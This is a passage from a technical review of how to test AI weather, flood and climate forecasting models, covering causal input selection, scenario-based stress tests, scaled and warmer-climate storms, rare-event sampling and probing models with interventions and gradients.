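Causal methods can still improve a forecast without recovering the whole causal diagram. In *Multidata Causal Discovery for Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecasting*, Ganesh S., Tam and colleagues (2025) used a version of PCMCI's first step to choose inputs for predicting changes in a hurricane's wind speed. They had 214 candidate inputs and 247 Atlantic storms, and withheld 31 of the storms for the final test. They ran the search at many levels of strictness, fitted a linear regression using each resulting list of inputs, and kept the list that predicted best on validation storms. They repeated this on seven divisions of the data and favoured inputs that appeared in at least four of the seven best lists.

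On the withheld storms, the causally chosen inputs gave better typical forecasts than inputs ranked by correlation, inputs ranked by a random forest, or all 214 inputs together, but only up to 72 hours ahead. The team then added six of the new inputs, describing wind shear, humidity and rotation around the storm, to the 21 in SHIPS, a statistical scheme already used by forecasters. A linear model with the additions did better than the original up to 72 hours but worse after that, and at 120 hours it was worse than always predicting the average change. The additions improved a small neural network's forecasts at every lead time. In tests closer to operational use, three of the six improved the forecasts.

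This is good evidence that causal selection can discard misleading inputs when there are few storms and many candidate inputs. It is weaker evidence of invariance, because the test storms came from the same ocean and nearly the same climate as the training storms. The search also pooled all the storms, which assumes that the same causes operate in each. Ganesh S. and colleagues describe the selected inputs as a plausible approximation to the true causes. Even with these inputs, the neural network predicted weaker intensification when the air near the storm's centre was moister, the opposite of what meteorologists would expect, so testers must separately check how a trained model responds to its inputs.

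*CauSTream* (2025) learns one causal diagram for the weather inputs and another for the movement of water between places, and uses both to forecast river flow. It reports substantial improvements over conventional methods, and its diagrams agree with established hydrology. The diagrams may not be responsible for the improvements, because the model also differs from those methods in other ways.

Most evidence on changed conditions comes from fields other than natural hazards. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal diagram to guide how it constructs inputs from tables of data, but it does not exclude inputs that are not causes. When the testers altered the inputs but left the mechanism behind the outcome intact, its performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. On US census data, it kept 91–95% of its performance when moved from California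 to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. The census result is more informative for a forecaster who cannot choose what will change, because the artificial changes were exactly the kind that invariance covers.

### Why using every input often wins

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the largest test of the idea, and it found evidence against it. The study used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several domains, such as different states or groups of people, so Nastl and Hardt could train models in some domains and test them in another. They used existing research to sort each task's inputs. In predicting diabetes, for example, they counted education and former smoking as causes, obesity as arguably a cause, and high blood pressure as an effect.

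In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were the most accurate, within statistical error, in both familiar and new domains. The causal models lost at least as much accuracy when moved to new domains. In five tasks, some inputs were known effects of the outcome, like the emergency calls, and adding them to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. Methods designed to learn invariant relations did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction was tested on six tasks and found causes in only one.

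Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory. Their simulations showed that causal inputs give better predictions once the shift is strong enough, and they conclude that typical tables of data do not meet the theory's conditions. Two replies try to identify which conditions were not met.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined the three tasks with the widest gaps. Many of the inputs labelled causal were the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while many of the others were stable. Either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders, so the test did not compare stable causes with unstable correlations. This is a serious criticism, but a flood agency would face the same difficulty, since it too would have to choose causes using expert knowledge and incomplete data.

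Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data on which a model using only the cause performed best. The outcome was y = ax + s**b**·**r** + noise, where x was the cause and **r** the supposedly non-causal inputs. The sign of s flipped between training and testing. As written, however, **r** helps to generate y, so flipping the sign of s changes how the outcome is generated. The simulation shows that leaving out an unstable input can help, but not that it helps because causes are invariant.

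A model that learns from causes can still fail when hidden confounders are distributed differently between domains, as Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens*. Such confounders can even reverse an apparent effect. Suppose floods in one valley have severities of 6 and 8 after 20 and 40 mm of rain, while floods in a second valley, where the soil is deep and absorbent, have severities of 2 and 4 after 60 and 80 mm. More rain means worse floods in each valley, but a line fitted to all four points slopes downwards. A model given only the rainfall, with soil as the hidden confounder, would learn that rain reduces flooding. An input that hints at the soil, such as the type of vegetation, would help correct this even if it doesn't cause floods. Reddy and colleagues prove that under such confounding a model needs to learn relations specific to each environment, and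 show that adding such inputs improves its predictions.

Their later slides, *When Shifts Happen*, suggest that much of the causal models' disadvantage came from leaving out likely causes. In new domains, boosted decision trees were 69.9% accurate with the strict list of causes, 76.7% with the arguably causal inputs, and 77.0% with all inputs. An agency that limits its model to the few causes it is sure of may therefore lose more accuracy than one that includes every plausible cause.

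A few observations made after the change can help to decide between models. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this for linear regression. The number of new observations needed to identify the better of two models is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their expected squared errors. In the emergency-calls example, Δ is 1.6 when the noise variance rises to 4, but only 0.064 when it rises to 1.6, so telling the rules apart would take about 25 times as many floods in the milder case. The choice matters little in that case, and fewer floods are needed after a large change, when it matters more. But an agency that needs a correct warning for the first flood after the change has no new observations to use.

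### From the diagram to a list of scenarios

A causal diagram may be most dependable as a tool for planning tests. The diagram can be incomplete, and the model under test does not have to be causal. For each arrow, the tester asks what could change it, whether the model relies on it, and which conditions would reveal the failure. For the invented flood, the tester's list might look like this.

| Relation | What could change it | Scenario to build |
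|---|---|---|
| Storm → rain and coastal wind | A slow summer storm that brings rain without wind | Record rain in calm air |
| Wet season → rain and soil wetness | A cloudburst after a drought, or a thaw before heavy rain | The same rain on dry, normal and saturated soil |
| Rain → flood severity | Burned or newly paved land, or rain beyond the record | The same rain before and after the change in land, then heavier rain than any on record |
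| Dam releases → flood severity | New operating rules, or an emergency release | A large release that reaches the town with the flood peak |
| Flood severity → emergency calls | A failed phone network, or a town already evacuated | A severe flood with few or erratic calls |

A model that relies on wind or calls is vulnerable to the changes in the first and last rows, while a rain-only model is not. Both are vulnerable to changes in how rain becomes a flood, and the rain-only model is especially vulnerable to unusual soil because none of its inputs measure soil conditions. The correct flood forecast also differs by row, because changing only the calls should barely affect it, whereas saturating the soil should raise it.

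The emergency-calls arithmetic helps testers decide how severe each scenario should be. If the calls become three times as noisy, the original rule still beats rain alone, so a test at that level would find no problem. The tester should increase the noise until the model falls below its pass mark, and then consider whether real calls could become that noisy.

If each of five relations can be intact or broken, there are 32 combinations, and in ten of them exactly two relations are broken. Testing each break separately is the natural start, but pairs of breaks with a common cause deserve priority over the rest. A single storm may bring record rain, knock out the phone network and force an emergency release from the dam. A model that passes a separate test for each of these could still fail when all three happen together.

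## Building scenarios that have never been observed

The invented river's levee overtops at a flow 30% higher than any in the training data, so testing the AI model on withheld floods can't show how it would forecast an overtopping. A tester can specify the conditions for such a flood and run the model on them. But nobody has measured the flood that would follow, so the tester needs another way to determine the correct forecast.

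A physics-based model can estimate the flood peak in a scenario that has never been observed. A conservation law can set limits on the peak, because rain that falls on a valley must soak in, evaporate, stay in storage or leave by the river. Knowledge of the process may give only the direction of change, for example that more rain on the same ground should not lower the peak. The model's estimate is the most useful of the three but also the most likely to be wrong.

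There are four main ways to build a scenario.

| Method | Good for | Plausibility check | Stand-in for the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale a past storm | Finding where the forecast stops responding | Rain amounts within what long records support, other conditions from a real storm | River model, water balance or direction of change |
| Replay a past event in a warmer climate | Familiar weather with more heat and moisture | Temperature, pressure and humidity that fit together | Physics-based weather model |
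| Draw rare events from large simulations | Extremes with a realistic build-up and an estimated probability | Simulated ordinary weather and moderate extremes that match observations | The simulation itself |
| Search backwards from a failure | The mildest conditions that defeat the model | Limits on each condition and on their combinations | Whichever stand-in suits the conditions searched |

### Named parameters instead of random noise

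Developers often test a forecasting model's robustness by adding random noise to its inputs. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, a position paper by Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), argues that noise cannot reproduce the way real systems fail. Independent random errors leave out the links between failures. When Winter Storm Uri hit Texas in February 2021, record demand for heating, frozen power plants and sensor failures occurred together, and one led to another.

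Randomly varying each hour's rainfall in a recorded storm won't produce the much wetter storms needed to test a flood model. Suppose a storm brings equal rain in each of 48 hours, and a tester multiplies each hourly amount by an independent random factor with a standard deviation of 20%. The changes mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the storm's total is only 20%/√48, or about 2.9%. A storm with 40% more rain is almost 14 standard deviations away, so in practice the tester will never generate one.

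Zhao and colleagues would have each test case record the parameters that define the scenario, the rule that applies them and a level of difficulty. They set four requirements for the parameters:

- An expert in the field can recognise each one as a real quantity.
- The tester can combine them.
- They describe a mechanism, not just a statistical pattern.
- Raising them makes the test harder in a predictable way.

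For the invented river, suitable parameters would be rainfall as a percentage of the maximum in the training data, soil wetness, storm length and the number of failed gauges. The tester could then report the amount of rain at which the model fails, as well as its average error.

Zhao and colleagues argue that larger models will still need testing on constructed scenarios, because the events that matter are missing from past data and a model may have memorised the disasters it forecasts well. They add that there are too few real disasters to rely on for testing. Developers could tune their models to the published parameters, so testers should leave some combinations unpublished.

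The paper reports no experiments, and its defence of artificial scenarios is incomplete. If a scenario only corrupts the inputs, for example by disabling a rain gauge, testers can still compare the model's prediction with the flood that actually happened. If it adds rain, the river would have behaved differently, and testers cannot work out how just by naming the scenario's parameters.

### Scaling a past storm

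Engineers who design dams and bridges already work with storms larger than any on record. They use design rain, the amount expected at a place once in, say, 100 years, based on a statistical analysis of station records. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) fed such rain to a long short-term memory network (LSTM) in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. This type of neural network takes in a year of daily weather and carries information forward from day to day, so it can account for snow and wet ground. LSTMs are still used, for example in AIFL, the global river-flow model that Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) developed at ECMWF and trained on 18,588 river basins.

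Baste and colleagues trained five LSTMs on ten years of data from 196 Swiss catchments (the areas that drain to each gauge). From a later period, they picked 201 days of very heavy rain in 25 of the catchments. They replaced the rain on those days, 34 to 139 mm, with amounts expected once in 50, 100 and 300 years, and spread some of the larger totals over three or five days. This method tests the finished model without removing any known extremes from its training data.

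The LSTM's forecast peaks levelled off as rainfall increased. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year rain was on average 39% heavier than the 50-year rain, but the forecast peak was only 6% higher. The highest flow forecast in any scenario was 60 mm a day, measured as a depth of water over the whole catchment. The forecast was no higher even with 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, although the training data included a flood of 183 mm a day.

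Baste and colleagues had no observed floods to compare with these forecasts, so they mainly checked whether the forecasts changed in the right direction. As the ground fills with water, the share of rain that runs off should rise or stay the same, but in the LSTM's forecasts it fell. The drop was clearest for one-day storms in catchments that produce a lot of runoff, and much weaker when the rain was spread over several days.

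Part of the explanation is in the network's last step. The LSTM calculates the flow Q from 64 internal values h₁ to h₆₄, each of which its design keeps between −1 and 1:

Q = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ < b + Σ |wᵢ|.

Training fixes b and the weights wᵢ, so the right-hand side is a fixed upper limit, however much rain falls. This limit averaged 73 mm a day for the five networks, but their forecasts stopped at 60 mm a day because gates, the parts of the network that control how much new information enters the memory, blocked much of the information about extreme rain. A tester who calculated the limit from the weights would therefore have overestimated what the model could forecast.

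Standard scores did not reveal this. On the same 201 days with the real rain, the LSTM had a smaller error than the hybrid model used for comparison, 1.08 against 1.22 mm a day. Only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01% of the total, had flows above 73 mm, so missing them added little to the LSTM's training error.

Larger networks and more data raise the limit but do not remove it, as Baste and colleagues found when they added catchments from the United States. All figures are in mm per day.

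| Internal values | Training data | Calculated ceiling | Highest forecast | Largest flood in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Swiss | 120 | 76 | 183 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 193 | 110 | 299 |

Giving the largest errors more weight in training raised the strongest response only from 60 to 63 mm. A newer version of the LSTM, designed to let strong signals through, did worse, reaching 52 mm.

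### Whether hybrid models solve the problem

Baste and colleagues tested a hybrid model, which combines a neural network with a physics-based model. In theirs, an LSTM sets the parameters of a simple river model that stores and releases water without losing any. The hybrid's forecasts rose by 51% in the three catchments where those of the LSTM alone rose by 6%, and reached 144 mm a day. They rose roughly in proportion to the rain, but hydrologists usually expect floods to grow faster than rainfall, so the hybrid's forecasts may also be too low for the largest storms.

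The order of the two parts matters, because a hybrid that ends with an LSTM still has the LSTM's upper limit on flow. In *Beyond Observed Extremes*, Guan, Shan and colleagues (2025) built hybrids in this order, passing soil water and snow from a physics-based model to an LSTM that then calculated the flow. They withheld from training the years with floods above the ten-year level in 416 central European catchments. The hybrids did better than the physics-based models on floods up to about 1.5 times the training maximum, but the advantage faded quickly beyond twice the maximum. Most of the hybrids' forecast peaks for the withheld floods stayed below the highest flow in training.

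Tests on real floods give the physics-last design only modest support. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, withheld the largest floods in a US dataset and found that a hybrid of this kind did slightly better than an LSTM on the most extreme ones. The design removes the hard limit without making the forecasts accurate.

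### Heavier rain on the invented river

The tester takes a real winter storm from the invented river's record and scales its rain to 120, 140 and 160% of the training maximum, leaving soil conditions and temperature unchanged. The regional flood office's physics-based model then calculates the flood peak for each scaled storm, because the record has no observed peaks for them.

| Rain, % of training maximum | Physics-based peak, m³/s | AI peak, m³/s | AI error | Within the 10% pass mark? |
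|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1,250 | 1,150 | 8% | Yes |
| 140 | 1,500 | 1,210 | 19% | No |
| 160 | 1,750 | 1,230 | 30% | No |

In the physics-based model, the river overtops the levee at both 140% and 160%. The AI never forecasts overtopping, because its peak flow stays below 1,300 m³/s. Each step adds the same amount of rain, but the AI's peak flow rises by 60 m³/s and then by only 20 m³/s.

The tester can check this levelling-off without the physics-based model. Suppose the heaviest rain in training was 100 mm and the catchment covers 2,400 km². The last step adds 20 mm of rain, or 48 million m³ of water. If the AI's extra 20 m³/s lasted two days, it would carry away about 3.5 million m³, or 7% of that water. If the ground is already soaked, it is not obvious where the other 93% would go. It could still leave in a longer flood with a similar peak, so the tester should add up the forecast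 flow over the whole event.

The tester must examine the probability of overtopping separately, because the town acts on that probability. With a forecast of 1,210 m³/s and normally distributed errors, the probability exceeds 10% once the standard deviation is above about 70 m³/s. A model with a wide enough spread could therefore trigger the evacuation at 140% even though its peak forecast is 290 m³/s too low. The model would not trigger it if the developers had set the spread from the small errors on ordinary floods.

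These scenarios cannot show whether the AI is better than the physics-based model the town would otherwise use, because that model generated them and therefore has zero error on them.

### Replaying a storm in a warmer climate

Multiplying the rain leaves the rest of the weather unchanged, although a wetter storm would usually come with different temperatures and winds. Replaying a past event in another climate changes the atmosphere itself and lets a weather model work out the consequences. In February 2017, an atmospheric river, a long band of very moist air, drenched northern California and contributed to damage at Oroville Dam. More than 150,000 people had to evacuate. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, replayed the storm in four steps:

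1. They took the ERA5 state of the atmosphere on 5 February 2017, about two days before the storm's first peak.
2. They used 20 climate models to estimate how much colder an average February was before industrialisation, and how much warmer it would be in 2080–2099 under very high emissions. They applied these differences to the temperatures in the starting state.
3. They adjusted the pressure and moisture to fit. Warm air takes up more room and holds about 7% more water vapour per degree, so changing only the temperature gives a state that no real atmosphere would be in.
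4. They ran the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and SFNO, a successor to FourCastNet, and compared the results with MPAS-A, a physics-based model with a resolution of 3 km over California.

MPAS-A simulated about 1 kg more water vapour above each square metre at the dam in the 2017 storm than in its pre-industrial version, an increase of 5–6%. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet gave similar figures, but SFNO showed almost no change. In the future climate, MPAS-A added about 4 kg at the storm's first peak and 6 kg at its second. The first three AI models also added moisture, but less than MPAS-A. They would have passed a test that checked only whether moisture increased in each climate. The shortfall could be found only by comparing them with a reference that gave the size of the increase.

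The results also depended on how the team prepared the starting state. When they changed only the temperatures, SFNO lost almost all the added warmth within a day. When they also adjusted the other variables, its forecast came close to MPAS-A's. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, however, moved further from MPAS-A after the adjustment. A poor result may therefore come from how the tester built the scenario, so it is worth preparing the starting state in more than one way.

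AI models are fast enough to repeat such an experiment hundreds of times. Baño-Medina and colleagues ran 540 versions based on FourCastNet and found a statistically significant increase in moisture at the first peak since pre-industrial times. The increase was not statistically significant in 21 runs of MPAS-A. But more runs reduce only the random error. If all 540 versions respond too weakly or too strongly to warming, their average will too. The study also covers only one storm, and its AI models date from 2022 and 2023, so its results may not apply to newer models.

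Models can also be tested on the warming that has already happened, which is a milder test but uses real observations. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, trained river models on data from 1960–1990 and tested them on data from 2000–2023 in 918 central European catchments. The LSTM was the most accurate in both periods, but it overestimated the effect of the change in climate. High flows fell by 3.6–9.7% in the observations, depending on the comparison, and by 7.0–13.4% in the LSTM's simulations. The hybrid and the conventional river model matched the observed changes well. Because the LSTM responded too strongly, while the AI weather models at Oroville responded too weakly, testers should not assume that AI models always underestimate the effects of warming.

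### Drawing rare events from large simulations

A long run of a physics-based climate model will eventually produce extremes that nobody has observed, along with the weather that led to them, but such runs take a lot of computing time. In 400 simulated summers, the chance of finding no 1-in-1,000-year heatwave is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%, and reliable statistics require simulating at least ten times as many years as the typical gap between events.

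Rare-event sampling concentrates the computing time on the runs most likely to become extreme. It needs a way to recognise them early, and Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used AI forecasts for this. They studied week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest in PlaSim, a relatively simple global climate model:

1. They trained an AI model to imitate PlaSim, using 100 years of its output.
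2. They started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July.
3. At set times, the AI forecast how hot each run would be at the start of August. The algorithm copied the promising runs and ended some of the others.
4. The algorithm gave each copy a smaller weight, so that the extra copies did not inflate the estimated probability.

For example, if a run with a weight of 1/400 splits into four copies, each copy has a weight of 1/1,600. The estimated probability of a heatwave is the total weight of the runs that end in one.

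PlaSim needs so little computing that the team could check the results against 50,000 ordinary simulated summers. The method gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary runs were reliable only up to about once in 50 years. For a 10,000-year heatwave, it generally cut the computing required by a factor of more than 100, though by one measure the reduction for France was only about tenfold. The older method, which copies whichever runs are already hot, levelled off at about the 100-year heatwave, which a tester could have mistaken for a physical limit on the heat.

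The AI only decides which runs to continue, and PlaSim's equations produce every heatwave, so a poor AI forecast wastes computing time without distorting the events. Letting the AI generate the events is riskier. When Lancelin and colleagues generated 50,000 summers directly with their AI model, its results were inaccurate even for heatwaves expected about once a decade. *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari, 2026) reports that an AI imitation of a climate model occasionally produced implausibly heavy rain and made extremes at single grid cells up to 10% too high or too low.

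To test an AI weather model on a sampled heatwave, the tester starts it from the simulated atmosphere a few days before the heatwave and compares its forecast with what the simulation produced. A poor forecast may be caused by the simulated starting state rather than the heat. AIFS made larger errors because ECMWF had upgraded the system that supplies its starting state, and a simulated atmosphere differs from ERA5 by much more. The tester should therefore first run the model on ordinary summers from the same simulation to measure its errors without extreme heat. Lancelin and colleagues also did not examine how closely PlaSim's rarest heatwaves resemble real ones.

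### Searching for the mildest failure

A reverse stress test starts from the failure and looks for the mildest conditions that would cause it. The method is familiar from banking, where a bank works out what would make its business fail. For a hazard model, the tester looks for the scenario s that solves

minimise severity(s), subject to error(s) > pass mark and s being plausible.

The graded difficulty levels that Zhao and colleagues recommend make this search possible. With one parameter, the tester can keep halving the interval between a pass and a failure. The invented river's AI model passes with rain at 120% of the training maximum and fails at 140%. If both models' peaks change steadily in between, the next three runs go as follows:

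- At 130%, the error is 14%, so the model fails.
- At 125%, the error is 11%, so it fails.
- At 122.5%, the error is just under 10%, so it passes.

The AI model stops meeting its pass mark at about 123% rainfall, and in the physics-based model the river overtops the levee at 124%. The AI model therefore becomes unreliable just before the flood for which the town most needs a warning. Halving the interval to find this limit works only if the error keeps growing with the rain, so the tester should also try a few values on either side.

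When several conditions can vary, the mildest failure is the most likely one, which may not be the one with the least rain. Suppose rain at 123% on normal soil has a yearly chance of 1 in 300. Rain at 110% has a chance of 1 in 60, and half of such storms fall on saturated ground. If the model also fails at 110% on saturated ground, that failure is more urgent despite the lighter rain, because its yearly chance is 1 in 120. These probabilities must account for how conditions occur together, since wet soil and heavy rain often come in the same season.

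Without a plausibility limit, the search will exploit oddities of the network. It can often find a tiny change to the inputs that ruins a forecast, but the altered values may form a scatter that no weather system would produce. Zhao and colleagues criticise such tests because the changes have no physical meaning. Restricting the search to named parameters, with ranges and combinations that a hydrologist has approved, avoids most of these false alarms.

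The physics-based model is usually the slow part of the search, so the tester can first run the AI model alone on thousands of scenarios and look for falling peaks, missing water or forecasts that have stopped rising. The tester can then run the physics-based model on the suspicious cases. This screening will miss a forecast that rises smoothly but too slowly, so the tester should also run the physics-based model on some cases that look normal.

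### When the stand-in is wrong

Physics-based river models can badly underestimate large floods. Guan and colleagues tested three such models on the withheld floods, using measured rain, and the typical forecast peaks were 54–69% too low. The LSTM's were 60% too low and the hybrids' 55–56%. Even on the smaller floods included in calibration, the physics-based models underestimated peaks by 41–53%. Poor rainfall data may explain some of this error, and the models were simple and used daily averages. Still, a tester who treated one of these models' output as the truth might have approved an AI model that predicted only about half the actual peak.

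The tester can work out how large an error in the stand-in would overturn each result. The AI model passes if its forecast is at least 90% of the true peak, so it fails if the true peak exceeds the forecast divided by 0.9.

| Rain, % of training maximum | Result against the physics-based model | True peak at which the result changes, m³/s | Difference from the physics-based peak |
|---|---|---|---|
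| 120 | Pass | 1,278 | 2% higher |
| 140 | Fail | 1,344 | 10% lower |
| 160 | Fail | 1,367 | 22% lower |

The AI would fail at 120% if the physics-based model's peak were even slightly too low, which was the usual error in the central European catchments. It would still fail at 160% unless the true peak was at least 22% lower than the physics-based model's. At 140%, the AI would pass if the true peak were 1,340 m³/s, but the river would still overtop the levee while the AI forecast 1,210 m³/s.

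The tester should first run the stand-in on the biggest floods in the record to judge how large its error might be. Adding physics-based models of different designs also helps, since wide disagreement among them shows that the answer is uncertain. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the three models that Guan and colleagues tested have different structures, yet their predictions were all too low.

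An imperfect stand-in for missing observations can still be useful if the tester knows which way it errs. Bouabid and colleagues tested whether retraining an AI climate model on past rainfall would also correct its forecasts for a much warmer world. In place of the missing observations, they used a high-resolution climate model that produces too much heavy rain. The AI model initially produced too little, so matching the stand-in required a correction in the same direction as matching real observations, but larger. After retraining on 1950–2015, the AI model reproduced the stand-in's heavy rain over land in 2080–2100 well. But retraining did not correct the pattern of where extremes increase most, which still came largely from the coarser climate model used for the original training.

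Testers can also go wrong by applying conservation laws and expected directions of change to an incomplete picture of the system. If the invented river spills on to a floodplain upstream of the town, its peak may level off as the rain increases, while the flood lasts longer. A physics-based model that omits the floodplain would then be wrong about the peak, and an AI model that shows the peak levelling off might be partly right. The total volume of water would still have to balance, so the tester should look for the missing water on the floodplain before concluding that the AI model is wrong.

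## Testing whether a trained model responds to causes

A scenario that changes rain, soil and temperature together can show that a model fails, but not which input caused the failure. To find out, a tester can change one input to the trained model, keep the others fixed and compare the new forecast with the original. This is the same intervention as in the causal diagrams, applied to the model instead of the river, and it requires no retraining.

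### Changing one input at a time

Let f be the model, x its inputs and δ the change to input j. The response is

Δ = f(x with δ added to input j) − f(x).

Physics seldom gives the exact response, but it often constrains four things about it:

- **Sign.** Moister air near a hurricane's centre should not weaken the storm. The neural network that Ganesh S. and colleagues trained on hurricane data got this wrong.
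- **Size.** Theory gives an increase in global rainfall of only 1–2% for each degree of warming. A climate model that raised rainfall by 7%, in step with water vapour, would have the right sign and far too much rain.
- **Timing.** A pressure disturbance travels no faster than sound, which covers about 7,000 km in six hours. Most weather signals are much slower.
- **Place.** Extra smoke should appear downwind of the fire.

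The rainfall figure comes from *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, by Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024). They recommend starting with simple cases that have a known answer, much as software engineers test each function before testing the whole program.

The tester should also try a change that ought to have no effect. Almost any change moves a forecast slightly, and this control shows how large a response must be to be meaningful.

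### Four experiments on Pangu-Weather

Atmospheric scientists have long run such experiments on physics-based models. Hakim and Masanam (2023) applied four of them to Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They expected a local change to immediately alter the forecast worldwide, because nothing in the training prevents it.

Weather changes anyway, which makes the effect of an added disturbance hard to isolate. Hakim and Masanam therefore started from a season's average atmosphere and held it still. If N is one step of the model and x̄ the average state, the model on its own would change that state by N(x̄) − x̄. They subtracted this change at every step:

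x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f,

where f is a steady push, such as heating. With no push and no disturbance, x stays at x̄ indefinitely, so whatever develops must come from the tester's change.

In one experiment, researchers warmed the model's tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 °C a day. The expected wind pattern formed near the heating, and waves spread towards both poles, with larger ones in the winter hemisphere. In another, a trough over the western North Pacific produced realistic storms in winter and much weaker ones in summer. In a third, an area of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if it started more than about 5 hPa deep. A strong disturbance intensified rapidly at normal humidity but decayed when the researchers set the humidity to zero.

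Hakim and Masanam's hardest experiment changed one variable at one level. They lowered the 500 hPa pressure surface by 100 m over part of the North Pacific and left the wind and temperature as they were. Air should first flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it until it circles the low. After one hour, the model's wind blew inwards at about 5 m/s. After three hours, it reached 10 m/s and had begun to turn clockwise, and after six it blew almost along the height contours. When they repeated the experiment on the equator, where rotation has little effect, the wind turned more slowly.

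Pangu-Weather got the sign, timing and location of the response broadly right in all four experiments, starting from states smoother than any in its training data. The size of the response is less certain, because Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies rather than running the same experiments on a physics-based model. Success in these tests is also weak evidence of skill on extremes, since Pangu-Weather still did worse than HRES on record-breaking winds.

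### Tracing storm Xynthia back to its causes

SFNO, one of the models from the Oroville experiment, receives 73 variables at about a million grid points, so changing its inputs one by one would take too long. A single gradient calculation gives the model's response to a tiny change in each input, using the same backward calculation that adjusts a network during training. Higgs (2026) notes that the gradient is closely related to the adjoint, which physics-based modellers use to trace a forecast back to its starting state.

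Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, studied Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010. They calculated how an AI model's forecast of wind energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on the atmosphere 36 hours earlier, and compared the result with an adjoint study of the same storm.

Both methods identified a narrow filament of moist air west of Portugal, and their patterns for temperature and wind were very similar. The team then altered SFNO's starting state in the direction of the gradients, by amounts comparable to ordinary measurement error. This raised the wind energy by up to 70 m²/s² in places, compared with a storm maximum of more than 200, and reversing the changes lowered it by about as much. When the team applied the same changes 20° further west as a control, the wind energy changed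 little or not at all.

SFNO linked the storm's winds to conditions high in the atmosphere, a link for which the team knows no physical reason. Its sea-level pressure also changed less than the physics-based model's, and it depended far more on geopotential, a measure of the height of the pressure surfaces, than on any other variable. This dependence probably explains why SFNO lost the warmth that Baño-Medina and colleagues added at Oroville, since the unchanged geopotential still matched the colder atmosphere.

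The two models used different starting data, variables and grids, so the team could compare their results only by eye. This comparison gives good evidence about the sign and location of the response but weak evidence about its size. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data. The storm made up only 0.01% of the samples, so memorisation is unlikely, but the test doesn't show how SFNO would respond in a kind of storm it had never trained on.

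### Why importance maps do not show causes

A gradient map is one kind of importance map. Another popular method, SHAP, divides a forecast among the inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, records how far each one shifts the forecast, and averages each input's shifts.

An invented example with rain and coastal wind shows what the result means. Let flood severity equal the true rain R, which has a variance of 1. The model receives a rain gauge reading G = R + e and the wind W = R + u, where e and u are independent and also have a variance of 1. Its best forecast is

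(G + W)/3.

When both inputs are 3, the forecast is 2, and SHAP attributes 1 to each input. This describes the model correctly, but the wind contributed nothing to the flood. A single-input test would reveal the difference, because raising the wind by 3 raises the forecast by 1 but would not change the river.

That response is not necessarily a fault, because the wind helps to correct a poor gauge as long as wind and rain arrive together, reducing the expected squared error from 1/2 to 1/3. The agency learns from the test that the model may predict poorly in storms that bring rain without wind.

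Kelp and colleagues also object that an importance map can highlight all the right inputs even if the calculation between input and output has nothing to do with the physics. The gradients for Xynthia were informative because the team could compare them with an independent physical result.

### Accurate pollution forecasts with inconsistent chemistry

Microsoft's Aurora is a large model trained on weather and climate data and then adapted to air pollution. In its developers' tests, it matched or beat the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), whose model computes the chemistry explicitly, on 76% of targets. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Aurora also preserves the relation between ozone and the nitrogen oxides NO and NO₂.

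Sunlight splits NO₂ into NO and an oxygen atom, which goes on to form ozone. NO then reacts with ozone and becomes NO₂ again. When the two reactions balance,

J[NO₂] = k[NO][O₃],

where the brackets denote concentrations, J is the rate at which sunlight splits NO₂, and k is the rate constant of the other reaction. Hu and colleagues calculated J from each model's forecasts. CAMS gave a coherent map. Aurora's was noisy, with visible traces of its grid, and had large gaps where it had forecast a negative concentration of at least one gas. Real air departs from this balance at night and near fresh emissions, so the contrast with CAMS is more telling than the values themselves.

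They then added 5 parts per billion (ppb) each of NO and NO₂ everywhere in the starting state. Twelve hours later, surface ozone was lower in 89% of grid cells, and its median had fallen by 6.1 ppb. A decrease is correct for many regions, because extra NO destroys ozone, but its size is harder to judge. Each molecule of NO removes one of ozone, so the added NO can directly remove at most 5 ppb, though slower reactions of NO₂ could remove more. In some places the forecast ozone fell below zero, which is impossible.

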